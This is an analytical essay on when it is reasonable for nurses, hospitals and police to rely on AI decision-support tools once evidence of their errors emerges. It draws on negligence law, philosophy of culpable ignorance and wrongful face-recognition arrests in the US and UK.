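# Reasonable reliance on AI decision support after evidence of harm

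## What makes reliance on an automated recommendation reasonable

A decision-support system is software that recommends, ranks or predicts but leaves the formal decision to a person. Hospitals use such systems to identify patients who may be getting worse, police forces to identify people in photographs, insurers to predict how long someone will need care, and armies to propose targets. All these systems make mistakes, and a person who acts on a mistake can do serious harm. The fault may lie with that person, with the organisation that installed the software, or with nobody. Lawyers and moral philosophers have long debated questions of this kind, but fault is harder to assign once someone publishes evidence that a system is wrong more often than its users thought.

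In an invented case, a surgical ward runs software that reads patients' vital signs and raises an alert when it predicts internal bleeding. On Monday an alert sounds for one patient. The nurse calls a doctor and leaves the other patients to the usual evening round. On Tuesday she reads a study that found the software misses more than half of the patients who bleed. On Wednesday the software is still running, and no alert has sounded for any patient on her full ward.

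The nurse, who receives the output and acts on it, is the *operator*. The hospital, which puts the system to use and sets the rules for using it, is the *deployer*. The company that built the software is the *provider*. On Wednesday the nurse has to decide what to do about each patient, and the hospital has to decide whether the software stays on. These are separate decisions, and either can be reasonable when the other is not. For example, a nurse can act reasonably in a hospital that should have switched the software off a month ago. For both decisions, *reasonable reliance* means reliance that a careful person in the same role, with the same information and means of checking, could accept.

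It matters which error the study describes. Suppose that 50 in every 1,000 patients bleed, and that the figures are these:

| Per 1,000 patients | Provider's figures | Tuesday's study |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 45 | 20 |
| False positives (wrong alerts) | 45 | 20 |
| Sensitivity (share of true cases flagged) | 90% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value (share of alerts that are correct) | 50% | 50% |
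| Patients with no alert | 910 | 960 |
| Of these, patients who bleed | 5 | 30 |

Sensitivity has fallen sharply, but an alert is as likely to be right as it was before. The nurse should therefore respond to an alert on Wednesday as fast as she did on Monday, but she should be less reassured when there is no alert. By contrast, the dangerous error in a police face search is usually a false match, in which the software returns the wrong person. Lowering the *match threshold*, the similarity score above which the search returns a candidate, produces more true matches but also more false ones.

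### Negligence and its four elements

Most claims about careless reliance fall under the law of negligence. In the United Kingdom, a claimant has to prove duty, breach, causation and harm (*The AI Criminal Mastermind*, 2026). The modern English idea of duty comes from *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932). Under that case's "neighbour" test, people must take reasonable care to avoid injuring those they can foresee their conduct will affect (*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, 2024). A nurse owes that duty to her patients.

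Breach means falling short of reasonable care. Causation means that the breach brought about the injury, so the claim fails if the patient would have died even after a prompt examination. A claim also requires harm, so carelessness alone is not enough.

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, concluded that existing law can settle most disputes about AI without special legislation (Legal IT Insider, *AI liability clarified?*, 2026). The Law Gazette reported one reservation, that there may be gaps in the law on proving causation when autonomous systems make the decisions. Decision support has a milder version of this problem, since the claimant may have to show that the nurse would have acted differently without the software.

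Most of the argument is about whether the clinician breached her duty of care. English courts apply the *Bolam* test, under which a clinician is not negligent if a responsible body of fellow professionals would have supported what she did. According to the law firm Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), that test still applies when she uses AI. Legal IT Insider reports the Taskforce's view that professionals may also be liable for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it.

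### How a warning changes the calculation

The best-known attempt to define reasonable care is Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier and struck a tanker, whose propeller punctured the barge's hull. Tugs nearby had pumps and could have kept the barge afloat, but the man in charge of it had gone ashore 21 hours earlier, and nobody knew it was leaking. To decide whether his absence was a fault, Hand made the owner's duty depend on the probability P that the barge breaks away, the loss L if it does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is at fault for omitting a precaution when B is less than P × L. Hand held that the owner should have had a man aboard during working hours, in a harbour where tugs were constantly moving barges.

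Two of the earlier cases Hand also reviewed bear directly on warnings. In one, the court found it negligent to leave a barge unattended despite storm warnings. In the other, the court excused a vessel whose bargee had left for the night, because the storm had not yet arisen and no danger was apparent. Keeping a man aboard presumably cost about the same in both cases.

The same reasoning applies on the ward. Suppose that examining one patient by hand costs £100 of staff time, that the examination always finds bleeding early enough, and that a missed bleed does £10,000 of harm on average. On the provider's figures, a patient without an alert has a 5 in 910 chance of bleeding, so the expected loss is about £55 and the examination costs more than it saves. On the study's figures, the chance is 30 in 960 and the expected loss is about £313. B is still £100, which is now less than the expected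 loss, so the nurse owes the patient an examination.

A warning does not always change whether an examination is due. With these probabilities, it does so only if a missed bleed costs between £3,200 and £18,200. If the cost is lower, no examination is due even on Wednesday, and if it is higher, the examination was already due on Monday, based on the provider's own figures. The cost of a death is surely above that range, so a hospital that assumes its duty to examine began when the warning arrived may be dating it too late.

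The hospital's decision requires a different calculation, because switching off the software means losing the 20 bleeds it catches. The size of that loss depends on the *comparator*, meaning what staff would do with the system off. If nurses working alone would find 15 of the 50 patients, the software still helps. If it replaced a night round that used to find 35, the hospital now finds 15 fewer in every thousand patients.

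Many tort theorists deny that reasonableness is a cost calculation. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) distinguishes economic theories, which treat negligence law as a tool for preventing accidents efficiently, from fault-based theories, which treat it as a way for a wronged person to get redress from whoever wronged them. On the fault-based view, the formula is defective because it nets the £100 against the £10,000 as if one person bore both, when the hospital pays the £100 and a patient bears the £10,000 loss. The formula also does not account for how harm is distributed, since P × L is the same even if most of the 30 missed patients belong to one ethnic group.

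I think the objection defeats the formula as a definition of reasonableness, but it weakens the point about warnings less. On either theory, the case for a precaution gets stronger when the risk rises and the burden stays the same. Selbst also notes that both camps would impose liability only where the person could have avoided the harm by acting differently. This condition creates problems when AI is involved.

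### Levels of knowledge, and why honesty is not enough

P depends on what a careful person would have known at the time, and lawyers distinguish degrees of knowledge. On Monday the nurse had no reason to know of the problem. If the hospital had emailed the study to every ward the week before and she never opened it, the email would still have been *notice*, information that would make a careful person question the system, whether or not the recipient did. She would have *constructive knowledge*, meaning that a court would treat her as knowing what reasonable inquiry would have revealed. If she read the study, she knew of the problem. If she also understood what it meant for the patients without alerts and skipped the examinations anyway, she disregarded a known risk. English and American criminal lawyers call that recklessness, and it can bring much heavier consequences than carelessness.

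*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) describes another grade of fault in some legal systems, "conscious negligence", in which a person foresees the risk but believes, or almost hopes, that it will not happen. This seems to me to fit a hospital that reads a study with evidence of harm from an AI tool and keeps using the tool because nothing has gone wrong on its own wards yet.

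What a user knows matters as much as how much she knows. A nurse who knows only that software makes mistakes, as everybody does, has no reason to do anything in particular. Tuesday's study gives her a reason to act because it identifies the patients she should now examine. General awareness can still come to require more of users over time. *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, which is about AI agents, suggests that negligence claims against users may matter more as the dangers become commonly known.

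*Good faith* is honest belief that the reliance is proper. It fully answers an accusation of lying or of knowingly using a bad tool, but not one of carelessness. The English courts settled this in *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837). A farmer built a hayrick near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him for weeks that it might catch fire, but he said he would chance it. The hayrick caught fire and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment. The court instead held him to the standard of a man of ordinary prudence, because a standard based on each person's own judgment would vary endlessly. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) observes that trustees and other fiduciaries, who must act in someone else's interest, may likewise breach their duty of care either by acting in bad faith or by failing to be prudently informed.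 Some rules called "good faith", including one in American search law, also require the reliance to be objectively reasonable.

### Culpable ignorance

Philosophers have worked on the same problem, and unlike courts they do not need an injury to consider it. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), William Clifford imagined a shipowner who doubts that his old ship is safe, talks himself out of his doubts, and sends it to sea full of emigrants. The ship sinks. Clifford held that the owner's sincere belief in the ship's safety is no defence, because he had no right to that belief on the evidence he had. Clifford added that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

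Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) describes a doctor who harms a premature baby's eyesight by giving too much oxygen, a danger he would have known about had he read a recent issue of his medical journal. Smith called the failure to read the "benighting act", meaning the act that leaves the doctor ignorant. When he later gives the oxygen, he believes it is good medicine. It is hard to say whether blame for the failure to read carries over to the treatment.

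Gideon Rosen argued in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) that a person who acts from ignorance is to blame only if the ignorance came from an earlier lapse for which she was also to blame. The chain of lapses has to end somewhere, and Rosen thought it could end only at a moment when she knew she ought to do otherwise and did not. Such moments are hard to identify, so he concluded that we can seldom be confident in blaming anyone. William FitzPatrick replied in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (2008) that blame does not require such a moment. In FitzPatrick's view, ignorance is culpable if the person could reasonably have been expected to correct it and failed to do so through laziness, arrogance or lack of curiosity.

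FitzPatrick's account is closer to the legal idea of constructive knowledge. I find it more plausible for organisations, because they can arrange their affairs so that nobody ever has the moment of clarity that Rosen requires for blame. Under both accounts, the nurse is blameless on Monday, because she had no sign that anything was wrong and no data from which she could have found out. The accounts differ less after a warning, because a safety officer who reads the study, thinks that someone ought to look into it and then files it away is to blame under both.

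### What a warning obliges people to do

A warning can create duties to check individual outputs, to investigate the pattern, and to restrict or stop use, and these duties fall on different people.

Checking outputs is mostly the operator's job, and it starts immediately. The nurse can take a pulse and look at a dressing. Clyde & Co advise clinicians to record why they chose the tool, how they applied its output to the patient, and why they agreed with it. These checks help only if the operator uses the other information she has. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation when other available information shows it is wrong, can make the checks meaningless, and experimenters have measured how often this happens.

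No nurse can investigate the pattern by herself. She may see one or two bleeds a month, far too few to tell a system with 90% sensitivity from one with 40%. Her part is to report what she sees. The hospital has the records, and the provider may have records from other hospitals too. Mayrhofer (2025), in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, derives a duty of this kind from German law, under which an enterprise must carefully select, instruct and supervise its employees and, in principle, its AI systems, and must coordinate the work between them. The enterprise must do what is "possible" and "reasonable", but need not remove every risk. Whether the system can stay on during an investigation depends partly on the harm expected in that time.

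The deployer decides whether to restrict or stop use, though a provider can also withdraw its product. Instead of stopping use entirely, the hospital could keep the alerts and bring back the night round, or use the software only for the kinds of patient on whom it works. Clyde & Co report that an NHS trust keeps a "non-delegable" duty of care to its patients, so it is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the tool was defective.

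A memo telling staff to be careful deals with single outputs but not with the pattern of problems across them. Deployers may be tempted to answer every warning with such a memo because it takes little effort.

### Selbst's argument that users cannot take care

A deeper problem with the memo is that care may not help. A breach of duty makes sense only if some level of care would have prevented the harm, and Selbst, a law professor at UCLA, argues that for much decision-support AI no such level exists. When a system copies what people can already do, they can spot its errors, such as a camera system mistaking a bus for a dog. But other systems are valuable because they find patterns that people cannot, and a doctor who gets an unexpected diagnosis from one of these has no principled basis for accepting or rejecting it. In Selbst's view, whether it was reasonable to follow one output therefore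 has to depend on whether it was reasonable to use the tool at all. If it was, missing an undetectable error cannot be unreasonable, and holding the doctor liable for it would turn negligence into strict liability, which is liability without fault. Injured patients who could not show negligence would then regularly go uncompensated, even if the tool reduced the total number of injuries.

Selbst allows for exceptions. Researchers who built an interpretable model of pneumonia risk found that it rated asthma patients as low-risk, probably because these patients seek help early and get emergency treatment. A doctor who can see that the model links asthma to low risk can overrule it, and might be negligent not to. Users may also learn over time which cases a system tends to get wrong, and that knowledge can become part of reasonable care. But Selbst doubts that this will happen quickly enough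 without legislation, because companies keep their error data secret, the systems change fast, and experience in one setting may not carry over to another.

One reply is that the argument sets the bar for foreseeability too high. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) reports Maarten Herbosch's position that liability remains possible as long as a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm, even if not the particular error. Abungu adds that developers should not be able to use opacity to avoid liability, because it results from their own choices. The reply is strong against developers, who are Abungu's subject, but incomplete against an operator. Selbst had already conceded that misdiagnosis is a foreseeable result of using diagnostic software. The nurse can foresee that some silent patient is bleeding, but she also needs something she can do about it.

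Sometimes the operator can easily check the output. A lawyer can look up every case that a chatbot cites, so *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) can treat fabricated citations as a foreseeable risk and leave responsibility with the lawyer who signs. When the operator has no such check, the deployer may have to take precautions instead. In *Deconstructing Design Decisions*, Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar (2024) imagine tumour-detection software that fails on unevenly lit photographs. The doctor may have had no reason to suspect the lighting, but a court could still ask whether the hospital should have tested the software or looked for peer-reviewed evidence, and whether better photographs would have cost less than better software. They also suggest that if the tool was too inaccurate to use at all, the hospital may be at fault rather than the doctor.

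Selbst's original argument assumes that the decision to adopt a tool is finished by the time anyone relies on an output. That is true for a nurse who relies on an output before any warning of harm. But a deployer, such as a hospital, that keeps the system running after a warning is choosing it again, with better information than it had the first time.

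## American police officers who acted on a wrong database record or face match

American courts were considering when police may rely on a computer well before face recognition was common. The early cases concerned warrants that a court had cancelled but a database still listed. They are governed by the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, including arrests. When police violate it, a judge can apply the *exclusionary rule* and keep the resulting evidence out of the trial. Under the *good-faith exception*, which dates from *United States v. Leon* (1984), prosecutors can still use the evidence if the police reasonably relied on a warrant that later proved invalid. The exception does not cover an officer who relied on the warrant honestly but unreasonably.

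### Cancelled warrants that stayed in the database

In January 1991 a Phoenix officer stopped Isaac Evans for driving the wrong way down a one-way street in front of the police station. The computer in the patrol car showed an arrest warrant for Evans, so the officer arrested him, searched the car and found a bag of marijuana. A judge had quashed the warrant 17 days earlier. Court staff were supposed to phone the sheriff's office to have the entry deleted, but neither office had a record of a call.

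In *Arizona v. Evans* (1995), seven of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices allowed the use of marijuana found when police arrested Evans on a warrant that a database wrongly listed as active. They reasoned that excluding evidence is meant to deter police misconduct and would deter nobody in this case, because court clerks have no stake in convictions and the officer would have neglected his duty if he had ignored the warrant. The chief clerk had also testified that such errors happened once every three or four years. Justice Stevens, dissenting, noted that she promptly contradicted herself by saying that her staff had found three more when they searched the files after Evans's arrest.

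*Herring v. United States* (2009), a U.S. Supreme Court case, involved a mistake in the police's own records. An investigator in Coffee County, Alabama, learned that Bennie Dean Herring had come to the sheriff's department to fetch something from his impounded truck. The investigator had a clerk ask neighbouring Dale County about warrants, and Dale County's database showed one. When the Dale County clerk looked for the paper warrant to fax it, she could not find it and learned that the court had recalled it five months before. Her correction took 10 to 15 minutes to arrive, and by then the investigator had arrested Herring and found methamphetamine and a pistol.

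The Court voted five to four to admit the evidence, because the error was isolated negligence somewhat removed from the arrest. *Herring v. United States* (2009), an extract for state judges from the Indiana Office of Court Services, includes the majority's standard. Evidence can be excluded only if the officer knew the search was unconstitutional or "may properly be charged with knowledge" of it, which is constructive knowledge. The majority reserved exclusion for deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct and, in some circumstances, "recurring or systemic negligence".

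*Evans* and *Herring* concerned whether prosecutors could use the marijuana and the pistol as evidence, not whether anyone owed damages for the arrests. The Court did not hold that the arrests were lawful. In both cases the prosecution accepted that the arrest had violated the Fourth Amendment, however sensibly the officer had behaved. Excluding evidence also does nothing for a person who was carrying nothing illegal. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting in *Herring*, expected the ruling to fall hardest on innocent people arrested because of careless record-keeping, and she thought they would seldom be able to recover damages.

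### Justice O'Connor's condition for trusting a record system

Justice O'Connor agreed with the result in *Evans* but wrote separately, joined by Justices Souter and Breyer, to point out that, apart from the clerk's mistake, the police might have been wrong to rely on the record system at all. She wrote that it would surely be unreasonable to rely on a system that has no means of keeping its records accurate and "routinely leads to false arrests". A department could therefore have strong reason to doubt the database even when an officer had no reason to doubt the warrant on his screen.

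Her example combines two defects, and she does not say whether one alone would be enough. They can occur separately, since a database that nobody audits might contain few errors and a carefully audited one might still produce false arrests every month. She also does not say whose knowledge counts. "The police" could mean the officer in the car, who sees one warrant at a time, or the department, which could count the errors. Souter asked in a short separate opinion whether deterrence should in future extend to the government as a whole.

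O'Connor compared record systems to informants. Police cannot treat an informant's tip as grounds for arrest if he does not explain how he knows, unless he is known to be unusually reliable. She cited one case in which the informant had been right more than a hundred times. On this view, a system needs a track record of reliability before police rely on it. But if it has one, a mistake discovered later does not make the earlier reliance unreasonable, because judges may not use hindsight.

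The trial judge in Herring's case used O'Connor's concurrence as a test, although a concurrence does not bind other courts. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief, *Herring v. United States*, he was willing to excuse errors by police record-keepers as long as the system had some mechanism to keep it accurate and did not routinely lead to false arrests. The Supreme Court majority came close to O'Connor's position. Where a defendant shows systemic errors, it wrote in the opinion reprinted in Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *Herring v. United States*, "it might be reckless for officers to rely on an unreliable warrant system". It then found no evidence that errors in Dale County were routine or widespread.

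Ginsburg answered that the record showed no routine practice of checking Dale County's database. She also asked how a defendant without money could prove that a police force had been reckless. Her objection is strong because a department that never audits its records produces no evidence of systemic error, so its officers' reliance continues to look reasonable. The majority said courts could still exclude evidence if police were reckless in maintaining a warrant system. That protects defendants only if failing to look for errors can itself be reckless, and the majority did not say whether it can.

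### A misread licence plate

On the night of 30 March 2009, a camera on a San Francisco police car misread one digit of a licence plate. Denise Green's burgundy Lexus had the plate 5SOW350, but the camera read it as 5SOW750, the number of a wanted grey GMC truck. The officers in the camera car could not make out the blurred photograph or the plate itself, and they already had a suspect in custody, so they radioed the alert.

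Sergeant Ja Han Kim heard the plate number and that it belonged to a grey truck. He then saw a dark Lexus whose plate began with the same three characters. He followed it and at one point stopped right behind it at a red light, with a clear view of its plate, but he did not read the remaining characters. When other officers arrived, they ordered Green out at gunpoint, and Kim had her kneel and handcuffed her. He ran her full plate number only after officers had searched her and the car.

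In the lawsuit that followed, nobody claimed that an unconfirmed alert was enough for a stop. A stop requires *reasonable suspicion*, a lower standard than the one for an arrest. The department knew that the plate reader made mistakes, and it trained officers to read the plate by eye and then confirm that the number was wanted. Dispatch had confirmed that the number was wanted, but nobody had read the plate by eye. The trial judge thought Kim had made a reasonable, good-faith mistake in assuming that the officers in the camera car had read it.

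In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision and held that a jury could find Kim's reliance unreasonable. Officers may generally rely on what colleagues tell them, so if the officers in the camera car had wrongly reported reading the plate, Kim would have been entitled to believe them. But they had not said whether they had read it, and he took their silence as confirmation. He also knew that the number belonged to a truck of another make and colour. The city argued that the mismatch pointed to stolen plates, which is possible, but the judges thought it was arguably a reason to look further.

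The ruling sent the case towards a jury and did not find Kim liable. Its reasoning is close to Learned Hand's formula. Checking the plate would have taken Kim a few seconds at a red light, and without the check police might point guns at an innocent driver, so even a low error rate would make it worth doing. Anyone can compare two plate numbers, so Selbst's worry that operators cannot tell when a system is wrong does not apply here. The department also contributed to the error by having no policy on whether the officer in the camera car or the officer making the stop had to check, so each could assume the other had.

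### Probable cause and qualified immunity

An arrest requires *probable cause*, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime. This takes more than suspicion but much less than proof at trial, and courts do not define it as a percentage. Someone arrested without probable cause can sue the officer for damages under a federal civil rights statute.

The officer may then claim *qualified immunity*. To defeat it, the person suing must show that the officer violated a constitutional right and that the right was clearly established at the time, so that the officer had "fair warning". This usually means finding an earlier decision on similar facts. Fair warning differs from notice, as defined earlier, because it concerns the law rather than the facts. An officer who knows that a piece of software is unreliable can therefore still be immune if no court has yet ruled on a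 similar case.

Whether an officer receives immunity therefore depends largely on how broadly the judge describes the right at issue. In Green's case, the Ninth Circuit asked whether the law already forbade seizing people without reasonable suspicion and using highly intrusive tactics on a cooperative suspect. The court found that it did and refused to grant Kim immunity before trial. A judge who instead looks for an earlier case about the same technology will rarely find one. Cities cannot claim qualified immunity, but they are liable only if their own policy or custom, including a serious failure to train, caused the violation.

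### Porcha Woodruff and the 73 candidates

In January 2023 a man told Detroit police that someone had stolen his car at gunpoint shortly after he dropped off a woman he had met that day. A woman later returned his phone to a petrol station. Officer LaShauntia Oliver took images of her from the station's surveillance video and asked for a facial recognition search. The image was not high-definition, and the woman's hat hid her forehead, eyebrows and hairline.

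The search returned 73 candidates, at least 72 of whom were wrong if they were all different people. An investigator narrowed the list to one, Porcha Woodruff, and two colleagues approved his choice. The next day the victim picked Woodruff's photograph from a lineup. Oliver requested an arrest warrant, which a police captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved. Police arrested Woodruff on 16 February, when she was eight months pregnant. Oliver said she saw immediately that Woodruff could not be the woman in the video, but that she could not disregard a valid warrant.

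Judge Judith Levy of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit against Oliver, *Woodruff v. Oliver*, on 5 August 2025. Because Oliver had obtained a warrant, Woodruff had to show that Oliver had knowingly or recklessly, not just carelessly, misled the magistrate about something that mattered to probable cause.

Levy therefore examined what Oliver knew when she wrote the request. There was no sign that Oliver knew Woodruff was pregnant, or that the lineup photograph was eight years old, since another detective had assembled the lineup. Oliver had Woodruff's criminal record, which listed a tattoo on her upper right arm, and had seen no tattoo on the woman in the video. Levy thought leaving this out of the request might have been negligent, but she did not find it reckless or important enough to undo probable cause, because the tattoo could have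 been small, faded or out of view.

Woodruff also argued that a fifteen-minute drive to her house would have cleared her. Levy answered that a warrant's validity depends on the contents of the affidavit, and that Woodruff had cited no law requiring an officer who knew of no evidence of innocence to investigate further. The warrant makes this case very different from Green's, in which Kim had no warrant and a jury could therefore ask whether he should have checked. Because Oliver had one, it hardly mattered how easy a check would have been. Under the law, the magistrate is supposed to provide the independent scrutiny, but a magistrate generally sees only what the officer has written down.

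The decision does not establish that police may arrest someone on a face match and a lineup. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which was not a party, had filed a brief arguing that the false match contaminated the lineup and left no probable cause. Woodruff's side told Judge Levy that it was not adopting this argument, so she did not rule on it. She called the ACLU's points about the technology's limits compelling, though, and found no evidence of how the investigator had narrowed 73 candidates to one. In a footnote, Levy added that Oliver would probably have had immunity anyway, because nobody had cited an earlier case that would have given her fair warning. Woodruff's lawyer said he planned to appeal, according to the Associated Press' *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*.

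### Why a lineup may not confirm a face match

In a photo lineup, police test a suspect by showing a witness his photograph among photographs of people nobody suspects. This works best when police suspect him for reasons unrelated to his looks, such as a fingerprint or owning the getaway car. If he is innocent, he should then resemble the culprit no more than the others do, and a witness who guesses among six photographs will pick him about one time in six. A face search selects people because they resemble the culprit. If the match is false, police show the witness an innocent lookalike beside five people who probably look less like the culprit, and an honest witness will tend to choose the lookalike.

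Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that the suspect is guilty, and that witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If they would pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, being picked raises the chance of guilt from 10% to 40%. If they would pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, being picked raises it only to about 12%. In both cases, the file contains a computer match and an eyewitness identification that supports it, but the two agree partly because both are based on the same resemblance.

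Woodruff's lineup photograph was not the one the search had found. Using a different picture shows that the resemblance was not limited to one image, but it cannot distinguish a culprit from someone who looks like her. Checking the account of the man found driving the stolen car might have done so. He had told police that the woman was called Trinidad and that they were Facebook friends.

The lineup that led to Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit was weaker still, if the allegations in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) are right. After a thief stole watches from a Shinola store in 2018, a face recognition search of the poorly lit security footage matched Williams's expired driving licence photograph, though not his current one. The detective then showed a lineup to a security consultant who had not been in the store that day and had only watched the same footage. She knew that the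 lead came from face recognition, and she made her choice by comparing the photographs with a still from the video. On this account, she only repeated the software's comparison by eye, and the warrant request did not mention that she had never seen the thief in person.

Sometimes a detective compares the photographs himself. In a letter to a Maryland police chief, the ACLU (2026) described the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman who spent six months in jail in 2021 over bank withdrawals in a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had named her after a face search, without saying who ran it. According to the letter, one detective wrote in an email that he was unsure how the bank had identified her and wanted "a separate verification". Another detective compared her arrest photographs with the bank's images, decided they showed the same woman, and applied for charges without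 mentioning face recognition. The doubts in the email were clear notice that the identification might be wrong. The later comparison could not resolve them, because it tested only whether Williams looked like the suspect.

### Evidence that contradicted the match

Judge Levy's reasoning depended on Oliver having no clear evidence that Woodruff was innocent. In a case in Reno, Nevada, the suspect was carrying such evidence. In September 2023 a face recognition system at the Peppermill casino matched Jason Killinger to a man whom the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, a trade-press report, describes what followed. Killinger had several identity documents, including a Nevada driving licence with his photograph, none of which showed the banned man's name. Officer Richard Jager, a rookie, phoned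 his sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger so that fingerprints could establish his identity. Jager said he suspected that Killinger was conspiring with someone at the state's motor vehicles department.

This looks like automation bias. Jager imagined a conspiracy to explain the licence instead of treating it as evidence against the match.

Killinger's amended complaint quotes Jager's deposition of 22 January 2026. According to the complaint, Jager took full responsibility and testified that an arrest based on face recognition required corroboration and that he had none, which counts against him. He also testified that the department's custom and policy was to accept matches from reputable businesses, which counts against the city. Jager had received training on face recognition by the time of the deposition, so his testimony is weak evidence of what he understood in 2023, although reading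 a driving licence requires no special training. In late March 2026 the judge allowed Killinger to add the city as a defendant over its training of officers. The judge did not find the city at fault, and no court has tested the lawsuit's allegation that Reno police made thousands of unlawful arrests in this way. The casino has settled.

Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, sued in June 2026 over his arrest in August 2024 for trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. Prosecutors have dropped the charges. According to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), a sheriff's office employee ran grainy surveillance images through a face search, which returned Dillon as a possible match, and a restaurant worker then picked him from a lineup. The police allegedly did not tell the court that an employee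 had called the suspect a "regular", that Dillon had said he had never been to the city, or that a licence plate search had found no trace of his car near the restaurant. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) also alleges that the false match tainted the lineup. If these allegations are true, Dillon has a much better case than Woodruff, because he can point to facts that police had and left out.

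News reports described Dillon as a "93 percent" match, which readers could easily mistake for a 93% chance of guilt. A face search produces a similarity score, which measures how alike two images are. Suppose a database holds ten million people, and one innocent person in a million would reach a given score. The search will return about ten innocent people. Even if the culprit is also in the database and reaches that score, each candidate has on average about a 1 in 11 chance of being him. If he is not in the database, every candidate is innocent, however high the score.

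The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the face search system used across Florida, blames the officer. Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest* reports that the office responded to the lawsuit by saying that results are never "matches", that police must investigate independently, and that only an officer who wrongly found probable cause is liable. The office also points to an agreement that required the Jacksonville Beach police to send officers for training before they used the system. If the officer in Dillon's case received that warning, his reliance is harder to defend. The warning is a weaker defense for the sheriff's office, which could have checked whether officers were heeding it. The ACLU says that news of another wrongful arrest based on the Pinellas system emerged earlier in 2026. That news cannot show what anyone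 knew in 2024, but it is relevant to whether training alone is enough now.

### Whether publicity puts an officer on notice

Detroit's police department knew about the problem before Oliver, the officer in Woodruff's case, requested her search. In July 2019 its officers arrested a man with the same surname, Michael Oliver, after a false match from a distorted still, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*. They arrested Robert Williams in January 2020. Newspapers reported both arrests that summer, and both men sued. James Craig, then the police chief, said publicly that the technology would misidentify people "96 percent of the time" if police used it by itself, according to the ACLU complaint. The ACLU of Michigan counts Woodruff as the sixth person in the country, and the third in Detroit, to report being falsely accused in this way.

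It is harder to say what the publicity meant for Officer Oliver. The reports described lineups that had appeared to confirm false matches, so a careful detective who knew of them would have looked for evidence unrelated to the suspect's face. The ACLU letter cites similar professional guidance, including a 2017 Justice Department template under which search results do not establish probable cause without further investigation, and a 2019 police chiefs' guide that calls a result "a strong clue, and nothing more". The National Institute of Standards and Technology had also found false positive rates up to 100 times higher for Asian and Black faces. A Detroit detective in 2023 therefore probably had notice of these risks, even if she had read none of it.

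That notice had little legal effect. Under the warrant rule, Woodruff had to prove that Oliver was dishonest or reckless, and newspaper stories that Oliver may never have read do not prove it. Publicity also cannot supply the fair warning needed to overcome qualified immunity. That warning usually comes from court decisions, and a settlement sets no precedent. Judges may also grant immunity without deciding whether the officer's conduct was constitutional, which leaves later officers without a ruling on the question. The city knew far more than Oliver did, but Woodruff's claims against it had ended by agreement in November 2024, so the court never had to weigh what the department knew.

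Publicity is also weak evidence of how often a system fails. The ACLU had counted 15 known wrongful arrests nationwide by June 2026. Without the number of searches, that total is not enough to determine whether face recognition "routinely" leads to false arrests, the condition in O'Connor's example. The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher, since cases can take years to become public. The ACLU sent its letter about Kimberlee Williams nearly five years after her arrest.

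In June 2024, Detroit settled with Robert Williams for $300,000 and agreed to limit how police use face recognition. Police may no longer arrest people solely because of a face match, or because of a match followed by a lineup. They need other reliable evidence that is independent of both. The agreement also requires training on the technology's risks and an audit of cases since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. Detroit had already started changing its policy after Woodruff's arrest, but a department can relax its own policy at any time, whereas a federal court can enforce the settlement for four years.

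The audit addresses the gap that Ginsburg saw in *Herring* by requiring the department to look for errors that nobody has sued over. The ban on relying on a match and a lineup addresses contaminated confirmation. Breaking a department rule does not by itself violate the Constitution. But a Detroit detective who has had the training and still requests a warrant based on a match and a lineup, without telling the magistrate where the suspect's name came from, will find it much harder to call the omission careless.

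## British police and a face search known to be biased

In September 2024, police leaders in the United Kingdom learned that their national face search was more likely to suggest the wrong person when the photograph showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. They raised the match threshold to reduce this bias, then lowered it again the next month because the search was producing too few leads. The journalists Wilding and Boffey reported this in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (December 2025), using police documents.

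The American cases depended mostly on what one officer knew. In Britain, the deployers themselves had the evidence of bias and decided how to respond to it, so the main question is whether they could reasonably return to the old setting.

### How a search of the Police National Database works

The Police National Database, which lets UK forces share intelligence, went live in 2011 and gained a face search in 2013. According to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, it holds about 19 million custody images, which are photographs police take of people detained at a station. Some of these people were never convicted of anything.

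An investigator who has a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera or a doorbell, sends it to a trained searcher, who uploads it as the *probe image*. Software from the company Cognitec scores how closely each custody image resembles the probe image and lists those that score above the match threshold, best first. The people on that list are the *candidates*. The searcher compares the faces by eye and passes any apparent match to the investigating officer, who is supposed to look again and find other evidence before acting. Official policy treats a match as intelligence rather than as evidence.

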